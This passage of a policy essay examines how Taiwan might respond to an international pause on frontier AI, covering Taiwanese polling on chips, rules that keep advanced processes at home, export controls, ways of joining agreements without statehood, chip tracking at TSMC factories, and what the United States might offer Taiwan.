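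Audrey Tang went further in 2023, while she was Taiwan's digital minister, by signing a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She later said that she considered AI, pandemics and nuclear proliferation similar risks, and climate change a greater one. She wanted the risk to be reduced with the public's help, "not by a handful of experts", as she put it in another speech. In December 2025 she told reporters that humans would remain "the superintelligence" and should steer AI to serve communities, according to the Taipei Times.

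Audrey Tang publicly endorsed a warning about extinction from AI while serving as a Taiwanese minister, but this caused no visible change in chip policy. Tang called for democratic oversight, which does not require anyone to buy fewer chips.

### What Taiwanese voters think of the chip industry

In February 2025 the Foundation for the People, a Taiwanese policy group, asked 1,042 people aged 20 or over about chips and the United States. The Taipei Times reported these answers:

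| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chip industry an "economic central mountain range" that protects Taiwan from Chinese military threats? | 83.8% | 8.8% |
| Is it a "silicon shield" that would prompt the US and other Western countries to intervene if China attacked? | 62.5% | 30.8% |
| Should the government let TSMC transfer its 2-nanometre process to the US if Trump presses harder? | 10.9% | 84.8% |

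At least a fifth of respondents thought that chips protect Taiwan but did not agree that chips would bring foreign forces to its defence. They may have been thinking of the losses China itself would suffer, or of the money that chips bring in.

The foundation recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements and weighted the answers to match the population by gender, age, region and education. It reported a margin of error of about three points, but that figure assumes a random sample, which this method does not produce. The foundation's chairman, Johnny Chiang, is also a leading politician in the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party. The question about 2-nanometre technology described the transfer as a concession to Trump, which probably increased opposition. These problems are unlikely to have reversed an 85 to 11 majority, but the 62.5 per cent figure is less reliable.

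In a September 2025 poll by the newspaper UDN, 50 per cent of respondents worried that TSMC was turning into "US-SMC". The figure is only a rough sign of unease, because *Poll* (Çıtak, 2025) gives no sample size and describes the same 50 per cent both as believing this is happening and as being concerned about it.

Wen-Chin Wu, a political economist at Academia Sinica, has run repeated surveys on how Taiwanese people see the United States and China. APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security* reports that respondents split sharply over whether TSMC's American investment strengthened deterrence and ties with Washington or weakened the silicon shield. Supporters of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party saw relations with the United States as friendlier than Kuomintang supporters did. More than half of all respondents expected American forces to defend Taiwan, but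 that share had fallen by about ten percentage points after Trump's election, and fewer than half thought the United States kept its word.

None of these pollsters asked about a pause. People who want TSMC's best technology to stay in Taiwan might not mind one, because it would not move any factories abroad. They would more likely object to who negotiated it. DPP voters could see a deal between Trump and Xi as a betrayal, while some KMT voters might welcome calmer relations with Beijing but see the deal as further proof that Washington is unreliable. Both reactions are guesses, but the government would have to deal with them because the opposition parties together hold a majority in the legislature.

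### Rules that keep the newest processes at home

Taiwan's technology rules show that its government wants to keep the most advanced chipmaking in Taiwan. In 2025 the legislature strengthened the government's power to block overseas investments that could harm national security. Officials later described a working rule called N-2, under which TSMC's foreign fabs should stay at least two generations behind its newest process in Taiwan. In July 2026 the Cabinet promised to keep the best technology at home. Roger Liu of National Sun Yat-sen University writes in *Beyond the Silicon Shield* that senior science officials also want research on new processes to remain on the island.

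These rules protect Taiwan's lead over other chipmaking locations, regardless of sales volume. A government that cares mainly about this lead could tolerate a pause that cut orders everywhere more easily than another fab in Arizona. The N-2 rule would help preserve the lead during a pause because it is based on process generations rather than years. Any delay to TSMC's next process in Taiwan would also delay when its foreign fabs could adopt more advanced processes.

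### Export controls as a test of what Taiwan will accept

Taiwan has already agreed to restrict some sales of AI chips, though slowly. In June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on an export blacklist, requiring Taiwanese companies to get government permission to do business with them. A year later, Taiwanese law still did not make it a crime to sell AI chips to other Chinese buyers without American permission. Officials could warn sellers that they might be breaking American rules, but could prosecute them only for some other offence. Their first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers, in May 2026, were on a charge of falsifying documents, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026).

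Taiwan's list of goods controlled for export to China covered 12 types of chipmaking equipment but left out the chips themselves, as 公視新聞 (2026), Taiwan's public broadcaster, explained in *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*. In October the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the government planned to add advanced chips and AI servers to the list. Smugglers would then face up to five years in prison, a fine of around $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Kung gave no start date, as 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026) noted.

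DPP legislators want to go further, with prison terms of up to ten years and explicit coverage of goods that reach China through a third country. Kung said in July that wider controls would affect the industry's interests and that several ministries had to assess them first, according to *台灣討論擴大先進半導體對中國大陸出口管制* (2026), a summary of Taiwanese press reports by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 6 December his ministry was still drafting the measures, 鉅亨網 reported.

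Kung attributed the plan to Taiwan's commitments in its trade agreement with the United States. His ministry intends to align Taiwan's rules with the American Foreign Direct Product Rule (Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). Under that rule, Washington claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Taiwan is therefore willing to limit its most valuable exports when Washington asks and offers something in return, in this case lower tariffs. But it has acted slowly, since the American controls date from 2022.

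A pause would require much more of Taiwan than export controls, which have cost TSMC little and keep Taiwan on Washington's side against Beijing. A severe pause would cost TSMC a large part of its sales and make Beijing a partner in the agreement.

Taiwan has been even more reluctant to use chips as leverage. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa during a dispute over the location of its office there, but reversed the decision two days later. The foreign minister then said that Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors. A government that backed down over South Africa probably wouldn't threaten to withhold chips from the United States to stop a pause.

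### Joining an agreement without being recognised as a state

Taiwan's deputy digital minister, Hou Yi-hsiu, said at a meeting in New York in September 2026 that other countries had misread the 1971 UN resolution on China's seat and used it to exclude Taiwan. He called the exclusion a huge loss for trusted AI supply chains and for AI safety worldwide, according to 蕃新聞's *數發部侯宜秀次長於聯大周邊會議專題演講 籲理念相近夥伴共塑「AI 向善」未來* (2026). Taiwan evidently wants a place in AI governance, but Hou spoke about trust and safe use and did not propose limits.

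Diplomats have already found several ways around China's objection to Taiwan's joining agreements as a state:

| Body | How Taiwan takes part |
|---|---|
| World Trade Organization | Full member since 2002, as a "separate customs territory" |
| Pacific tuna commission | Takes part in decisions as a "fishing entity", through a separate document |
| World Health Assembly | Observer by yearly invitation from 2009 to 2016, then shut out |
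| International Atomic Energy Agency | Accepts inspections under an agreement that includes the United States, but has no seat |

Beijing tolerated Taiwan's invitations to the World Health Assembly while the KMT governed Taiwan, but the invitations ended after Tsai Ing-wen of the DPP became president. If Taiwan's participation in a pause depended on a similar invitation, China could threaten to end it whenever Taiwanese voters elected a government Beijing disliked.

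The tuna commission is a better model for Taiwan than the nuclear arrangement. Its members wrote a special category into the founding treaty, so Taiwan can accept the same duties as everyone else without signing as a state. An agreement to pause frontier AI could include a similar category for "chip-producing economies". The nuclear arrangement would be easier to negotiate, since it already exists and gives Taiwan no seat for China to object to, but Taiwan would take on all of the duties without getting a vote.

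Some Taiwanese experts might prefer a modest arrangement. At a legislative hearing on chip smuggling in November, the trade scholar Hsueh Ching-wen recommended technical cooperation with friendly countries and saw no need for an international agreement, 公視新聞 reported. But he was talking about smuggling, which is a smaller problem than verifying a pause.

### Counting chips at the factory

Taiwan would matter to any agreement that tracked AI chips because almost all of them pass through a few TSMC fabs and packaging plants there. The chips are harder to track once they are in servers, which could be anywhere.

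Inspectors could start by counting wafers. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest accelerator chips. Suppose 10,000 wafers go into a fab, enough for 600,000 chips, and the company declares that 300,000 of them worked. If 60 per cent actually worked, the declaration would leave out 60,000 chips. MIRI's draft requires monitoring for anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, so the missing chips could supply thousands of stocks large enough to require monitoring.

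Inspectors who count wafers would therefore also need the test results for each batch, which are among TSMC's most closely guarded secrets. They could instead count finished chips as they leave the packaging lines and record each chip's serial number. Packaging is probably the better place to count, because each accelerator is joined to its memory there and inspectors would not need to know how many chips had failed earlier.

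Taiwan is somewhat prepared for technical work of this kind. In an interview published by the digital ministry (moda), Tang, then minister, said that Taiwan's cybersecurity institute planned to work with NIST, the American standards agency, on ways to test frontier models. Tang added that the developers had responded well. Testing models and tracking chips take different skills, but both require foreign companies to trust a Taiwanese body with secrets.

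Factory inspections in Taiwan would still not cover the millions of accelerators that companies already own. They would also miss the chips that SMIC makes in China, and covering those would require Beijing to accept inspectors in its own fabs. Taiwan's share of the inspection work would shrink once TSMC opened packaging plants in Arizona.

### Whether a monitoring role would protect Taiwan

An essay published by Australia's Lowy Institute argues that Taiwan could build an "AI shield" by becoming indispensable to AI infrastructure and governance as well as to chipmaking. A threat to Taiwan would then also threaten the international AI order, which would give Taiwan's allies more reason to help. The essay also warns that other governments can turn this kind of strength into leverage against Taiwan.

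Nuclear inspections give some evidence on the first claim. International inspectors were already visiting Taiwan before the missile crisis of 1995 and 1996, and their work did not prevent it. The comparison is imperfect because very few countries depended on Taiwan's reactors.

A monitoring role would also add little protection for Taiwan in a war that stopped the fabs, because there would be no new chips to count and the other members would lose little information. The role would matter more in a quarantine or takeover that left the fabs running, because China would then control both the chips and the count. The United States could no longer trust the agreement. This would partly close a gap in the silicon shield by giving the United States a reason to resist even if its own orders kept arriving.

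The same role would expose Taiwan to new pressure. Beijing could insist that it alone had the authority to invite inspectors to what it calls a Chinese province. It could also claim that Taiwan was hiding chips and start inspecting ships to enforce the agreement, a much better excuse for a quarantine than customs law. Taiwan's record on smuggling would make that claim easier to believe. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung, for example, have charged eight people over the illegal shipment of AI servers to China.

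Beijing already objects when Taiwan controls chip exports for Washington's benefit. In June 2026 a spokesperson accused the DPP of pursuing economic decoupling to advance independence, according to a Chinese state media report carried by Taiwan Sun, *Taiwan's DPP slammed for plan to tighten AI chip exports to mainland*. If China joined a pause, it would have less reason to object, because Taiwan would be enforcing rules that Beijing had accepted.

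Negotiators could reduce the danger by confining inspections to factories and data centres and barring any member from enforcing the agreement at sea on its own. China might ignore that clause in a crisis, but it would then be openly breaking a treaty it had signed. Without such a clause, a monitoring role would probably bring Taiwan more pressure than protection.

### What might win Taiwan's support

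Taiwan would most easily accept a pause that began with mild limits. A training cap would barely affect TSMC's sales. If governments later wanted to limit chips, they could announce the schedule about three years ahead, which would let TSMC fill the orders its customers were already planning and stop building capacity it would not need.

Taiwan would also want arms, preferably before the pause started. Washington would need Chinese cooperation throughout the agreement, so a promise to deliver missiles in three years would be worth much less than missiles already in Taiwan. When the United States told China in 1982 that it would gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan, it gave Taiwan the Six Assurances, one of which was that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about those sales. This time, Taipei would probably ask Congress to give the same assurance in writing.

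Arms sales would not replace Taiwan's lost income, because Taiwan pays for the weapons. The delayed $14 billion arms package would cost about NT$450 billion, more than the tax revenue Taiwan might lose in a full year if TSMC stopped making accelerators altogether. Under a severe pause, Taiwan would need American grants or loans as well as weapons.

The most valuable offer would be an explicit American promise to fight for Taiwan, but China would not accept that as part of a pause. Washington could make the promise separately, at the risk that China would then refuse to sign. Taiwanese voters might also discount the promise, because few of them think the United States keeps its word. Wu's surveys compared arms sales with presidential commitments, official visits and military patrols, and found that people regard some of these as real guarantees and others as symbolic. To win public support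 for a pause, Taiwan's government would need one that people regard as a real guarantee.

Washington would give up less by offering Taiwan a formal role in an AI agreement than by offering any of these. Liu describes technology as a partial substitute for the alliances that Taiwan cannot have. A formal role would be a bigger diplomatic gain than almost anything Taiwan has won since joining the World Trade Organization. That might persuade a DPP government to accept a mild pause, but it probably wouldn't make up for losing a fifth or more of TSMC's revenue.

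### Whether Taiwan could refuse

If Washington and Beijing agreed on a pause, they would need Taiwan's consent for very little of it:

| Form of pause | What it would require of Taiwan | Could Taiwan stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Nothing | No |
| Training cap with chip tracking | Inspectors in its fabs and packaging plants | It could delay or weaken the tracking |
| Freeze on total capacity | Acceptance of fewer orders | No, because customers would stop buying |
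| Halt to making accelerators | An end to production | In law perhaps, but hardly in practice |

Washington did not need approval from Taiwan's government when it made TSMC drop Huawei in 2020, and it could stop TSMC from making AI accelerators in the same way. TSMC could look for buyers in countries outside the agreement, but it would risk losing the American equipment and software it needs to make its other chips.

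The United States has also made Taiwan give up a technology that Taiwan thought important for its survival. Taiwan secretly worked on nuclear weapons for years, partly because China had them. In 1988, after a senior scientist defected with evidence of the programme, Washington forced Taiwan to end it and close its largest research reactor. Taiwan received no defence treaty in return. Chips bring in far more money than the reactor did, and American companies need them, so Taiwan would have more to bargain with this time.

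Taiwan used some of that bargaining power when it refused Lutnick's 50-50 split, which needed its cooperation. A pause on buying chips does not require Taiwan's help, but tracking chips does, and the main thing Taiwan could withhold is access to its factories. It would get the most in return for that access before an agreement began, while nearly all the packaging lines were still on the island.
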